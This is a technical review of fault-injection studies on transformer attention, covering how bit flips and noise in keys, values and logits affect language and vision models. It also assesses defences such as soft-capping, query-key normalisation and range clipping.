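In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) give a general bound on how much errors in cached keys can change the attention weights. As long as the logits stay within a fixed range, the change is at most proportional to the length of the query vector and the size of the error. They call the bound deliberately conservative, and the changes they measured were well below it. A more basic limitation is that the bound considers only the size of an error, although errors of similar size can have completely different effects.

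Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, show this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that answered 200 questions about facts in short passages. It scored 66.5% with its normal cache and 18% when the passage had a blank in place of the answer. The researchers then corrupted only the first of the cache's 28 layers in two ways.

| Corruption | First layer only | First eight layers | All 28 layers |
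|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Similar keys from other passages | 69.5% | 61.5% | 0% |

Both corruptions, noise and genuine keys from other passages, targeted an average cosine similarity of 0.822 between the new keys and the originals. Noise in a single layer made the model nearly useless, while genuine keys from other passages did no harm in the same layer.

The noise was far more extensive than a single hardware fault. A cosine similarity of 0.822 means that the noise was about 0.7 times as long as the key, and it affected every key in the layer, up to 65,000 numbers. Every key in a row therefore had its own logit error, and the order of the keys could change completely. A single faulty key can take weight from the others but can't change the order of the others. For comparison, *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that one bit flip in the KV cache lowered average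 accuracy by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points. The effect depended on where the flip occurred. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with flips in layer 8 and 73.3% with flips in layer 9.

Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to competition between keys. Softmax weights each key relative to the others, so a small shift can change which key gets the most weight. They reject the alternative that attention greatly amplifies unnatural errors, because noise changed the head's output only about 1.5 times as much as natural variation of the same size. But they measured this with small displacements, and the exponential has its strongest effect on large ones. Competition and amplification are also hard to separate, since a key gets the most weight when the exponential multiplies its odds by enough.

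The choice of the first layer may have made the result more dramatic. In the larger Qwen2.5-3B, keys have an average length of 172 in the first layer and 22 in the others. If the 1.5B model is similar, noise proportional to key length would be much larger in the first layer. For a query of length 30 in a head with 128 components, it would typically shift each logit by about 28 there, compared with 3.6 in other layers. If most of the first-layer length comes from a bias shared by all keys, replacement keys from other passages would do much less harm, because softmax mostly cancels the effect of that bias.

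A further test by Deng and colleagues fits this explanation. They destroyed one layer of the cache at a time. The score was 18% with no damage, zero after they destroyed either of the first two layers, 15.5% after layer 14 and 25% after layer 27. This is weak evidence because they ran the test only once and on only four layers, but it suggests that the collapse may depend on which layer is corrupted.

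In the same setting, errors in keys did far more damage than errors in values. Replacing 5% of the key components with noise cut the score from 18% to 1.8%, while doing the same to the values cut it only to 17.5%. With single bit flips, *Not All Errors Are Equal* found almost no difference between keys and values. Most single flips are too small to change which key gets the most weight, whereas noise in 5% of the components disturbs every logit in the row. The noise was also similar in size to the original numbers, so it could not produce the huge values that make a flipped exponent bit in a value vector dangerous.

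## Testing a model by fault injection

In a fault-injection test, researchers deliberately corrupt a value while a model runs and compare the result with a clean run. Most published tests compare large components, such as attention and the feed-forward block, and few test the logits. The results depend on the level at which the fault enters, its site, the bit corrupted, the stage of inference, the measure of damage and the number of trials.

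### Choosing the fault and the measure

| Level | What the researchers do | What it reaches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software hook | Run a function that changes numbers just before or after a named part of the model | Parameters, inputs and outputs of each part | Nothing inside a GPU kernel |
| GPU instruction | Flip a bit in a register, the small store that holds an instruction's operands | Arithmetic and memory addresses inside kernels | Slow |
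| Particle beam | Expose a running chip to neutrons | The whole chip | No control over where a fault strikes |

Hooks are fast. LLMFI, the tool behind *Not All Errors Are Equal*, adds only 10% to 15% to the running time. Chai and colleagues worked with GPU instructions, and summarising a single text passage took trillions of them, so they tested single passages and questions instead of whole datasets. Beam time is even scarcer. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* combines more than 70 hours in a neutron beam with more than 600 hours of software simulation. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work, reporting that a particle strike in shared memory or in the GPU's scheduler can produce INF, NaN or huge values, and that ECC reduced silent corruption but did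 not eliminate it.

An error injected into an intermediate result affects one pass through the model, while an error injected into a parameter lasts until someone reloads the model. On the programming test HumanEval, the average accuracy of LLMFI's three main models was 42.4% without faults. It fell to 40.2% with one flipped bit in an intermediate result during prefill and to 38.2% with one flipped bit in a parameter.

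Most researchers flip one random bit, and most such flips are harmless. Howard (2025), in *GoldenTransformer*, flipped only fraction bits in GPT-2's parameters and found a statistically significant rise in perplexity for just one of ten layers. Ten tests at the 95% level would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. Single flips may also be too mild, since most of the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' GPU simulations had several wrong bits. In LLMFI, flipping two bits of the same parameter instead of one raised Phi-3.5-mini's average loss from 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

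The stage at which a fault occurs matters most in multiple-choice tests, where the first generated token is the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 83.7% without faults. A bit flip in an intermediate result lowered it to 82.8% during prefill and to 79.5% while the model was computing the answer token. Later flips had no effect.

Accuracy changes only when a fault changes an answer, so smaller damage is better measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and the faulty output probabilities. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) split this divergence into two parts. The first is a flattening of the output probabilities, which rescaling the output logits could undo. The second is a scrambling that remains after any rescaling. They simulated chips that check their own arithmetic and discard any block of four products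 that fails the check. In models trained without such faults, both kinds of damage grew quickly as the fault rate rose from zero, and they grew faster in models trained on more text. A test on a briefly trained model may therefore underestimate the damage to a model trained for longer.

The number of trials sets the smallest effect a test can detect. If a fault changes the outcome with probability f, the standard error of the measured rate after n trials is √(f(1 − f)/n). Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 trials. If no fault changes the outcome in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

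### Why hooks on projections miss the logits

Most of these models run in PyTorch, which attaches hooks to modules, the named building blocks of a model. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are modules, as is the output projection. Between them, the program calls one fused attention kernel, which computes the head's output from the queries, keys and values. The kernel keeps the logits, the running maximum, the exponentials and their sum only briefly, in the GPU's registers and on-chip memory, where hooks cannot change them.

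With a fused attention kernel, a hook can corrupt a key before the kernel starts or the head's output after it finishes, but it can't corrupt an individual logit. Switching to unfused attention is not enough by itself, because hooks attach to modules and common model code calls softmax as a plain function. Researchers have to edit the attention code so that it computes the logits, changes one and then applies softmax. This works best on short texts, since the program must store the full table of logits.

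Edited attention code still has no running maximum, so researchers need a modified kernel or instruction-level injection to test faults in that value. Chai and colleagues chose instruction-level injection, partly because layer-level tests miss the effects of fused operations and the KV cache.

### A test that isolates softmax

Comparing attention with the feed-forward block can't show what softmax contributes, because the two differ in many other ways. A better test compares attention with itself:

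1. Run the model without a fault and record the attention weights in one layer.
2. Run it again with a fault upstream of attention, for example in one token's vector just before the layer computes its query, key and value.
3. Repeat the run with the same fault, but overwrite the layer's attention weights with the recorded ones.
4. Subtract the damage in step 3 from the damage in step 2.

In step 3, the fault can reach the output only through the values and the residual addition. The difference is therefore the damage that depends on wrong attention weights. Injecting a fault into a stored key is a good way to check the set-up, because restoring the weights should then bring back the clean output.

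The earlier row, with logits 1, 0 and 2 and values 10, 20 and 30, has an output of 24.2. If a fault in the second token's vector raises its logit by 3 and its value from 20 to 40, the output becomes 34.9. Restoring the clean attention weights but keeping the faulty value gives 26.0, so 8.8 of the total error of 10.6 depends on the wrong weights.

Restoring the clean value instead, while keeping the wrong weights, gives 21.5, which is below the clean output. Most of the damage here needs both errors at once. If P and V are the clean weights and values, and P′ and V′ the faulty ones, the total error is

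P′V′ − PV = (P′ − P)V + P(V′ − V) + (P′ − P)(V′ − V)

The last term is the joint effect. Running the test once with clean weights and once with clean values separates it from the other two terms.

One more run can show whether softmax amplified the logit errors or limited them. It replaces the faulty weights with those a linear response would produce, p + Jd, where J is the softmax Jacobian and d is now the column of logit errors. If one of 1,000 keys with equal logits has a logit error of 6.9, its weight is 0.008 under the linear response and 0.498 under softmax, so softmax amplifies the error. With an error of 3,072, the linear weight is 3.07 and the softmax weight is 1, so softmax limits the error. The studies below compare components without these controls.

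### What LLMFI measured

The main experiments in *Not All Errors Are Equal* used Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Gemma-7B on 13 tasks. In each run, LLMFI flipped one bit at a random place in a random layer, with ten runs per question. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks with longer answers.

Most of the accuracy loss came from flips in one bit. Phi answered 84.00% of the BoolQ questions correctly without faults. Flipping bit 14, the top exponent bit of float16, in an intermediate result during prefill lowered this to 62.79%, while flips in other bits left it at 80.46% or more. (The printed upper end of that range, 92.89%, is probably a misprint, because it is almost nine points above the score without faults.) If only bit 14 mattered, a random flip would lower accuracy by 21.21/16, or 1.33 points,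 on average, which is close to the measured loss of 1.29 points. About 15 of every 16 trials with a random bit are therefore of little use for studying how a large error spreads.

In the final layer, the down projection was the component most vulnerable to faults. Faults there lowered the three models' BoolQ scores by 7 to 10 points, to 76.8%, 72.1% and 74.6%. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values were moderately resilient.

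This is weak evidence about softmax. The faults occurred while the model was processing the last token of the prompt, so a wrong key could change only that token's own logit in each head. The attention result also includes the effects of wrong value vectors, which bypass softmax.

### Can the test tell key faults from value faults?

LLMFI's most relevant experiment flipped bits directly in Phi's KV cache. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was 84.16% with faults in keys and 84.28% with faults in values, compared with 85.20% without faults. Only the key faults pass through softmax, so if softmax strongly amplified typical faults, they should have lowered accuracy clearly more than the value faults did.

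The gap of 0.12 points is too small for this test to measure reliably. The paper doesn't state the number of ARC questions, but the main ARC scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,162 (for example, 85.20% is 990 correct answers). Ten faults per question would give 11,620 trials each for keys and values, and the gap would be about 14 answers.

If trials are independent and faults only turn right answers into wrong ones, key faults did this in 1.04% of trials and value faults in 0.92%. Both assumptions favour the test. With n trials for each type of fault, the standard error of the difference is about √((0.0104 + 0.0092)/n).

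| Trials for each of keys and values | Standard error of the gap | 95% range for harm from key faults relative to value faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,162 (one per question) | 0.41 points | 0.5 to 2.6 times |
| 11,620 (ten per question) | 0.13 points | 0.9 to 1.5 times |

Even with ten trials per question, the gap is smaller than its standard error. In the same experiment, Phi's overall loss from cache faults was 0.78 points, which puts its accuracy at 84.42%. This is higher than with either key faults or value faults alone, which also suggests that noise is at least as large as the gap. Detecting a true gap of 0.12 points with 80% probability would take about 107,000 trials each for keys and values. If bit 14 causes all the harm, flipping only that bit would reduce this to about 6,700, because every trial would then be informative.

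The experiment ran 11,620 trials each for key and value faults, which makes it unlikely that key faults were twice as harmful on average. But it doesn't rule out amplification, because most flips change a logit by less than 0.1, too little for the exponential to matter. Softmax both amplifies and limits the effect of a flip in bit 14 of a key, but does neither for the same flip in a value, and these different mechanisms can produce similar accuracy.

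The differences between layers may also be less certain than they look. Accuracy was 82.50% with cache faults in layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in layer 9, which would match 99 and 88 correct answers out of 120. If each accuracy was measured on only 120 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

### Faults in GPU instructions

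Chai and colleagues injected faults into six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. With one flipped bit per run, 78.3% of the faults were masked on average, and 21.7% crashed the program or changed the text. With eight flips, 85.6% of runs crashed or produced changed text. Eight independent faults would give almost the same rate, 85.9% (1 − 0.783⁸).

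Most of the failures were crashes. In a further 3,000 runs per model with single flips, the researchers found 200 cases of silent corruption, about 1.1% of runs if that is the total for all six models. More than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause, usually an illegal memory access. Tests with hooks miss these crashes because hooks change data but not addresses.

Numerical errors caused 89% of the silent corruption. In one case, a bit flip changed an operand from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷ while the program was calculating a reciprocal, which softmax can use for its final division. Address errors, such as writing a correct number to the wrong place in memory, caused the other 11%.

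Flipping the top exponent bit, bit 30 of a 32-bit register, again caused far more silent corruption than flipping the low-order bits. It corrupted the output silently in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2, which are 26.5 and 95.8 times the low-order rates. If all 31 other bits behaved like the low-order ones, bit 30 would account for 46% of the silent corruption in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama. The ratio for Llama is imprecise because, with 500 runs per bit, the low-order rate is based on only a few cases. Crashes were spread much more evenly over the bits.

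The paper also measures how often a change in a component's output made the final output wrong. The rate was highest for the final matrix that produces the output logits, at more than 18% in Qwen3-0.6B, probably because no later layer can absorb an error there. It was about 3% to 6% for both attention and the feed-forward block, and generally below 2% for normalisation. Unlike faults injected through LLMFI's hooks, these faults could occur inside the attention kernel. The similar rates for attention and the feed-forward block suggest that softmax does not make attention much more or less fragile overall, although opposing effects could also cancel out.

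### Errors before and after softmax

*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the matrix products inside attention separately. The models multiplied 8-bit integers and summed the products as 32-bit integers, and the researchers flipped high-order bits in these sums. As in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators*, the output projection and the last feed-forward matrix were by far the most sensitive. The researchers attribute this to the normalisation step that follows both. They describe the product that yields the logits as resilient because softmax converts the logits to values between 0 and 1.

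The paper also ranks the components in more detail by voltage. Lowering the voltage from its normal 0.90 volts saves energy but causes more errors. For each component, Xie and colleagues looked for the voltage that minimized total energy consumption, including the energy used to repeat faulty calculations. A lower optimum indicates that a component tolerates more errors, though the figures also depend on the paper's own error-correction method.

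| Matrix product | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Keys | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Values | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Logits | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Weighted sum of the values | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Output projection | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Last feed-forward matrix | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The logits tolerated more errors than the weighted sum in OPT but fewer in LLaMA, so coming before softmax does not reliably make a computation resilient. The clearest difference is between the products inside attention and the two projections that add their results to the token's vector.

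Like softmax, converting keys back to 8 bits limits errors. The program does this after computing the keys, so even an enormous error can't push a key past the largest 8-bit value. Xie and colleagues found that this limit made the damage from high-order flips in keys level off.

They also varied the number of errors while keeping their total size constant. Resilient components tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did severe damage. A limit on the damage each error can do would produce this pattern. A logit error of 20 is usually enough to give one entry nearly all of a row's attention weight, so an error of 3,000 does hardly any more damage, whereas the same total split into errors of 20 could corrupt 150 rows.

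### Vision transformers

Vision transformers apply the same attention mechanism to patches of an image. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023), Xue, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in the results of individual multiplications and additions, including those inside non-linear functions. They then protected one component at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered. Protecting the feed-forward block's matrix products helped most. Protecting attention's matrix products helped much less, which they attribute mainly to softmax's limited output range.

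That explanation applies to only part of attention, because the values, the weighted sum and the output projection bypass softmax or come after it. The feed-forward block also receives more faults, because it performs about 1.7 times as many multiplications as attention in ViT-B, one of the four models tested.

Faults inside the non-linear functions also did some harm, although these functions perform only a small share of the operations. The study groups softmax with GELU, the non-linear function in the feed-forward block, so it gives no separate figure for softmax.

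In *Error Resilient Transformers*, Ma, Amarnath and Chatterjee compared the effects of faults in queries, keys and values. They flipped bits in one output number in a thousand, one type of matrix at a time. Faults in the values destroyed almost all of a vision transformer's accuracy, with a relative error of 89.4%. The next most vulnerable matrix, the first one in the feed-forward block, had a relative error of 8.1%. Faults in the queries and keys did little damage, and in a separate test on the same model, faults in the parameters that produce them had almost no effect. Ma and colleagues attribute this resilience to softmax.

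The result is good evidence that softmax can limit the effect of very large errors, but these faults were far more frequent than ordinary hardware faults. If the model had the common size of 197 tokens with 768 components each, about 150 numbers per layer were wrong, and about five of them had a flipped top exponent bit. In float32, such a flip can turn an ordinary number into one near 10³⁸. Softmax limits the effect of this error in a key but not in a value.

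Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped bits in the parameters of two small vision transformers. In float16, bit 14 was again critical, and flips in the other bits did little damage. They report that accuracy drops drastically with fewer than six random flips in the whole model. Six flips in float32 parameters hit a top exponent bit in only about 17% of runs, so the average accuracy probably combines many undamaged runs with a few ruined ones.

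### Single parameters that ruin a model

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, looked for single bit flips that cause a language model with 8-bit integer parameters to collapse. They started with runs in which many random flips had caused a collapse, narrowed down the cause and replayed the suspected flip by itself. They verified three such flips, each of which changes the sign bit and so shifts the stored integer by 128, half of the format's range.

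| Model | Location of the parameter | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | First feed-forward matrix | 25.17 | 2,480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gate matrix of the feed-forward block | 6.13 | 428,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | Value matrix in attention | 5.18 | 21,800 |

Each of the three parameters multiplies an unusually large input. That input had the highest peak of any input component in the Qwen layer (141) and the Llama layer, and the second highest in the OPT layer. The output error is the parameter's error times its input, so even an error limited to the range of an 8-bit integer can cause a huge output error.

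None of the three flips was in a query or key matrix, and the one in attention corrupts values, which do not pass through softmax. This is only weak evidence that query and key parameters are safe. They make up about a sixth of the tested parameters in OPT and Llama and a sixteenth in Qwen, so three failures at random locations would all fall outside them about 65% of the time.

Such bits are extremely rare. In a separate test, Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of the bits in Qwen2.5-7B, about 15.7 million, in each of 1,000 runs, and perplexity rose above 100 in only 3.4% of them. If a single bit caused each failure, the model has about 115 such bits among its 52 billion. A test that flips one random bit per run would hit one about once in 450 million runs. Tests of ordinary size can estimate average damage, but they will almost certainly miss failures this rare.

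### Why the studies disagree

The largest disagreement is over whether faults in keys or in values do more harm. Most of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the size and number of injected errors and in the numeric format.

| Study | Errors | More harmful | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Errors Are Equal* | One random flip in a float16 cache | No clear difference | Few flips are large enough to matter |
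| Deng and colleagues | Noise in 5% of the components | Keys | The noise disturbs every logit but creates no huge values |
| Ma and colleagues | Many flips in float32 numbers | Values | Nothing limits a huge value |
| Xie and colleagues | Flips in 32-bit sums, later converted to 8 bits | Keys, slightly | The 8-bit format limits errors in values |

The studies' results also differ for the output projection, which was among the most sensitive parts in *ReaLM* but only slightly vulnerable in Ma and colleagues' vision transformer. A fault there initially damages one token's vector. A perplexity test counts every token's prediction, so the damage directly affects the score. An image classifier usually computes its answer from a single summary vector, so a damaged patch may barely affect the result. An error in a value vector, by contrast, can reach every token in the same layer.

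Normalisation appears to be both the cause of fragility and the safest component because the two findings concern different faults. Chai and colleagues measured errors that first appeared in the output of a normalisation step, while Xie and colleagues studied huge numbers that entered the step from the preceding matrix.

LLMFI found the last layers most vulnerable. Xie and colleagues found the early layers slightly more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues measured their highest error rate for Llama-3.2-3B, close to 30%, in its first layer. In its layer test, LLMFI injected faults while the model was processing the last prompt token, so an error in an early layer could corrupt only that token's keys and values. Xie and colleagues injected faults during prefill, when an error in an early layer can corrupt the keys and values of many tokens in all later layers. Repeating LLMFI's test during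 prefill would show whether the injection stage explains the difference.

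## Limiting the damage a corrupted logit can do

Most of the damage in fault-injection tests comes from a few huge values, so one defence is to limit how large values can get. Several measures do this whether or not a fault has occurred. Some are already common in large models, where they keep training stable or make quantisation easier.

A protective measure keeps a corrupted key from dominating only if the largest logit error it allows is below the domination threshold. For one of 1,000 equally weighted keys, that threshold is 6.9. In the table, s is a logit, c is the cap, R is the largest key component seen on clean runs, and q is the matching query component.

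| Measure | Formula | Largest logit error it lets through | Below 6.9? | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-cap | c·tanh(s/c) | 2c, or 100 for c = 50 | No | Stable training |
| Query-key normalisation | Divide each query and key by the root mean square of its components | 2√D, or 16 for D = 64, if the fault comes first; otherwise no limit | Usually, if the fault comes first | Stable training |
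| Extra term in the denominator | exp(s) / (1 + sum of exponentials) | No limit | No | Quantisation |
| Range restriction on keys | Move components outside −R to R back to the limit | 2Rq/√D | Only if R and q are small | Hardware faults |
| Dropped blocks | Leave out four products of the dot product | Sum of the four products, divided by √D | Usually | Low-energy chips |

### Soft-capping

tanh(x) is close to x near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so replacing each logit s with c·tanh(s/c) leaves small logits almost unchanged and keeps all logits between −c and c. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of open Google models, lists caps of 50 for attention logits and 30 for output logits.

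Suppose 1,000 keys all have a logit of 10, which the cap turns into 9.87. If a bit flip adds 3,072 to one of them, the cap reduces that logit to 50. That is still 40 above the others, so the corrupted key's weight relative to each of them grows by a factor of about exp(40), or 2 × 10¹⁷, and it receives nearly all of the row's attention weight. Healthy logits are much closer together. *Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (2026) reports measurements from GPT-2 and a smaller version of it on 128-token texts. The keys that together held 99.9% of a row's weight had logits within about 7 of one another in the median row, and within 10 in 99% of rows.

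The cap does prevent overflow. Since tanh of infinity is 1, an infinite logit becomes 50 and no longer turns the row into NaN, although a logit that is already NaN stays NaN. The head then returns the wrong key's value vector, which is less destructive than NaN but harder to notice. Altenbernd and colleagues expect that the extreme logits in their fault-injection runs gave nearly all the weight to one key, which a cap of 50 would not have changed.

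A lower cap can prevent a corrupted key from dominating, but it also weakens healthy attention. With a cap of 15.7, the corrupted key in the example ends up 6.86 above the others, just under the threshold. Without a cap, a healthy key with a logit of 20 among 999 keys at 10 holds 0.957 of the weight. The lower cap shrinks its lead from 10 to 4.6, and its weight falls to 0.09. A model trained with this cap could compensate by pushing the other logits further down, but then a corrupted key could dominate again. Any fixed limit on the logits that lets a healthy key dominate also lets a corrupted one do so.

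Soft-capping lets small errors through almost unchanged. At a logit of 10, a cap of 50 passes 96% of a rounding error. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) describes soft-capping as an adaptive way of scaling the logits down, and also reports a test of halving them all. Halving would reduce the error of 3,072 to 1,536, which makes no practical difference.

### Normalising queries and keys

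Query-key normalisation acts one step earlier. In its simplest form, it divides each query and each key by the root mean square of its own components:

k ← k / √((k₁² + … + k_D²)/D + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every query and key then has length √D. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so after division by √D every logit lies between −√D and √D. That is ±8 for a head with 64 components and ±11.3 for one with 128.

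A key with a logit of 8 would still dominate 1,000 keys with logits of 0, but a corrupted key's logit is rarely that large. Suppose a bit flip turns a key component of 0.75 into 49,152 before normalisation. Normalisation shrinks that component to 8 and all the others almost to zero. If the matching component of the normalised query is 0.5, the logit is 0.5 × 8/8 = 0.5, whereas without normalisation it would be above 3,000. In general, the corrupted key's logit becomes plus or minus the matching query component, which is typically about 1 in size. The key can dominate 1,000 keys with logits of 0 only if nearly all of the query's length is in that component.

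The key still loses its content, so a token that should have received most of the attention may get very little. A huge component in a query has a similar effect on its whole row. Each logit in the row becomes the matching component of its key, and attention spreads over many tokens instead of going to one.

Infinity is an exception, because normalisation divides an infinite component by an infinite root mean square. This gives NaN, and every logit computed from that key becomes NaN. Without normalisation, some of those logits would have been −INF, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

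This protection only covers faults that occur before normalisation. The program normalises the queries and keys, rotates them according to their positions, and then computes the logits. Serving programs usually cache the keys after both normalisation and rotation, so if the same flip from 0.75 to 49,152 occurs in the KV cache, it raises the logit by 3,072 as before. Normalisation doesn't make such flips less likely to be dangerous, because most normalised components are below 2 in absolute value and so have a top exponent bit of 0. It also doesn't protect against faults in the dot product or the finished logit.

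Cached keys therefore need protection in memory. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) proposes an error-correcting code that protects the range each number lies in rather than its exact bits. If a fault moves a number into another range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. This works only if the code detects the fault, and it leaves a small error.

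Two common variants of normalisation weaken the limit on the logits:

- Many models multiply each normalised component by a learned factor, called a gain. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model for data in tables, describes gains in one layer that kept growing during training. If the query gain and the key gain for a component are both 3, the corrupted key's logit is nine times as large. A typical value of 1 becomes 9, which is above the threshold.
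- Some models normalise the keys of all heads together. This limits only their combined length, so one head can have much larger logits than the rest. With 12 heads of 64 components, the limit rises from 8 to 96. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) blames the combination of this variant with a particular training algorithm for logits that kept growing, and reports that normalising each head separately suppressed the growth.

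Normalising all heads together also spreads hardware faults. A huge component in one head's key makes the shared root mean square huge, which shrinks the same token's keys in every other head almost to zero.

Developers adopted normalisation because logits can grow out of control even without a hardware fault. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), the logits of an 8-billion-parameter model quickly passed 50,000 without normalisation, and each query put all its attention weight on a single key. Normalisation also slows training, by almost 10% according to *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open language model.

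### Tests with low-precision errors

No published bit-flip test seems to compare the same model with and without a soft-cap or query-key normalisation. The nearest evidence comes from *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, in which Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) added small numerical errors while training GPT-2 and similar models. In their first tests, the training failure that Qiu and Yao had traced to biased rounding appeared only with a special attention kernel that kept its running totals in bfloat16. Models trained with standard kernels, which keep these totals in float32, did not fail.

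Rounding the gradients of the feed-forward or value matrices to 4 bits also made the query matrix grow until training failed in all four runs. With query-key normalisation in each head, none of four runs failed, even though the gradients were still rounded.

In another experiment, the researchers let training go wrong and switched on a remedy once the largest logits in a layer averaged more than 30. Normalisation rescued both runs, but Qiu and Yao's change to the row maximum didn't rescue either when applied this late. A soft-cap of 30 worked only if the gradient calculation accounted for the flattening of the tanh curve. This suggests that the cap helped by weakening the updates to the query and key matrices as well as by limiting the logits.

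These are good results for errors that push in the same direction over thousands of training steps. A single bit flip during inference is a different problem because it creates a huge logit at once, without any weight updates.

Query-key clipping, which worked in this experiment, could make a hardware fault worse. It multiplies the length of the longest query by that of the longest key and divides by √D. If the result exceeds a threshold (here 30), it scales down all the queries and keys until the result equals 30. Suppose the longest query has length 8, and a fault gives one key in a 64-component head a length of 49,152. Clipping then multiplies every logit by 0.0006. The corrupted logit falls from 3,072 to 1.9, so the key can't dominate, but healthy logits of 10 and 0 become 0.006 and 0, which flattens attention in every row.

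A related method, used in training the Kimi K2 model, rescales the parameters that produce a head's queries and keys when its largest logit passes a threshold. It does nothing during inference, and during training a single corrupted logit could make it shrink the parameters of a healthy head unless the program ignores such outliers. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists this method and soft-capping among remedies for unstable training, which is what they were designed for.

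### An extra term in the softmax denominator

Ordinary softmax always distributes a total weight of 1, even if no token is relevant. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))

This is equivalent to adding a key with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zeros. If all the real logits are very negative, the extra key gets most of the weight and the head outputs almost nothing. Miller hoped this would remove the outliers that make models hard to quantise, but had not yet tested it. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the open models GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use a similar term, learned separately for each head.

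The extra term does not change the ratio between the weights of two real keys, so an error d still multiplies the corrupted key's weight relative to every other key by exp(d). It only raises the domination threshold, to ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ)) − s, where the sum runs over the other keys. For 1,000 keys with logits of 0, the threshold rises only from 6.907 to 6.908. If all the logits are −10, it rises from 6.9 to 10.04, still far below an error of 3,072.

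The extra term is more useful against downward errors. Suppose one key has a logit of 5 and the other 999 have logits of −10, so the first gets more than 99% of the weight. If a fault pushes the first key's logit far below zero, ordinary softmax gives all the weight to the other 999 keys, and the head outputs an average of irrelevant tokens. With the extra term, those 999 keys get only 4% of the weight in total, so the head's output is close to zero, which is probably less harmful.

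### Clipping to a recorded range

Range restriction, designed for hardware faults, records a layer's smallest and largest outputs on clean runs and later corrects any value outside that range. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) sets out-of-range values, INF and NaN to zero in the linear layers of attention, with limits recorded on 20% of the training data. In a model that detects objects in street scenes, a bit flip in an intermediate result caused wrong detections in 6.0% of runs without protection and in almost none with it. For flips in parameters, the rate fell from 7.0% to 1.0%.

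These methods do not restrict softmax because doing so would harm accuracy. Clipping the attention weights to the range recorded on fault-free runs would not help much anyway. If one key received nearly all the weight in its row during those runs, the upper limit is close to 1, and a corrupted key can also take nearly all the weight without exceeding it.

Clipping the keys can work better. If all components of a key lie between −4 and 4, clipping to that range limits the logit error from one faulty component to 0.5 in a 64-component head when the matching query component is 0.5. With a query component of 5, the error can reach 5, which is still below the threshold for 1,000 equal keys. Outliers require a wider clipping range. If one healthy key component reaches 250 in a 128-component head, a single range for the whole layer allows an error of 22 even with a query component of 0.5. Such a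 layer would need a separate range for each component.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, adapted range restriction to language models. Recording limits in advance took them between 5 and 218 hours on one type of GPU, depending on the model and task. Limits recorded on the wrong kind of text also clipped healthy values, which spoiled 1.1% to 1.8% of the answers in a test without any faults. FT2 therefore sets its limits afresh for each prompt:

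1. While the model generates the first token, FT2 records the smallest and largest output of each protected layer. It replaces any NaN with zero, but has no limits to apply yet.
2. It doubles the recorded limits. In one test, the original limits clipped so many healthy values that the model made more errors than without protection.
3. For all later tokens, it moves out-of-range values back to the limit and sets NaN to zero. It doesn't set large values to zero, because language models have some large values that they need.

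Across seven models and three sets of questions, FT2 reduced the rate of wrong answers caused by faults by 92.92% on average and increased running time by 3.42%. With FT2, 0.25% of runs still gave wrong answers, compared with 2.61% with Global Clipper, which leaves the feed-forward block unprotected. These rates exclude answers whose wording changed but whose meaning was still right. The tests covered only faults in the outputs of linear layers, not faults in the KV cache or in the logits themselves.

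FT2 clips neither queries nor keys. Sun and colleagues tested the linear layers of one model by leaving one unprotected at a time. Faults caused wrong answers in 0.29% to 0.38% of runs when the unprotected layer produced queries, keys or the input to the feed-forward block's non-linear function, and in 0.75% to 1.82% when it was one of the other three layers, which include the value and output projections. They attribute the resilience of queries and keys partly to the division by √D that follows. But dividing 49,152 by 8 still leaves 6,144, so the limit that softmax puts on the weights is a more likely reason.

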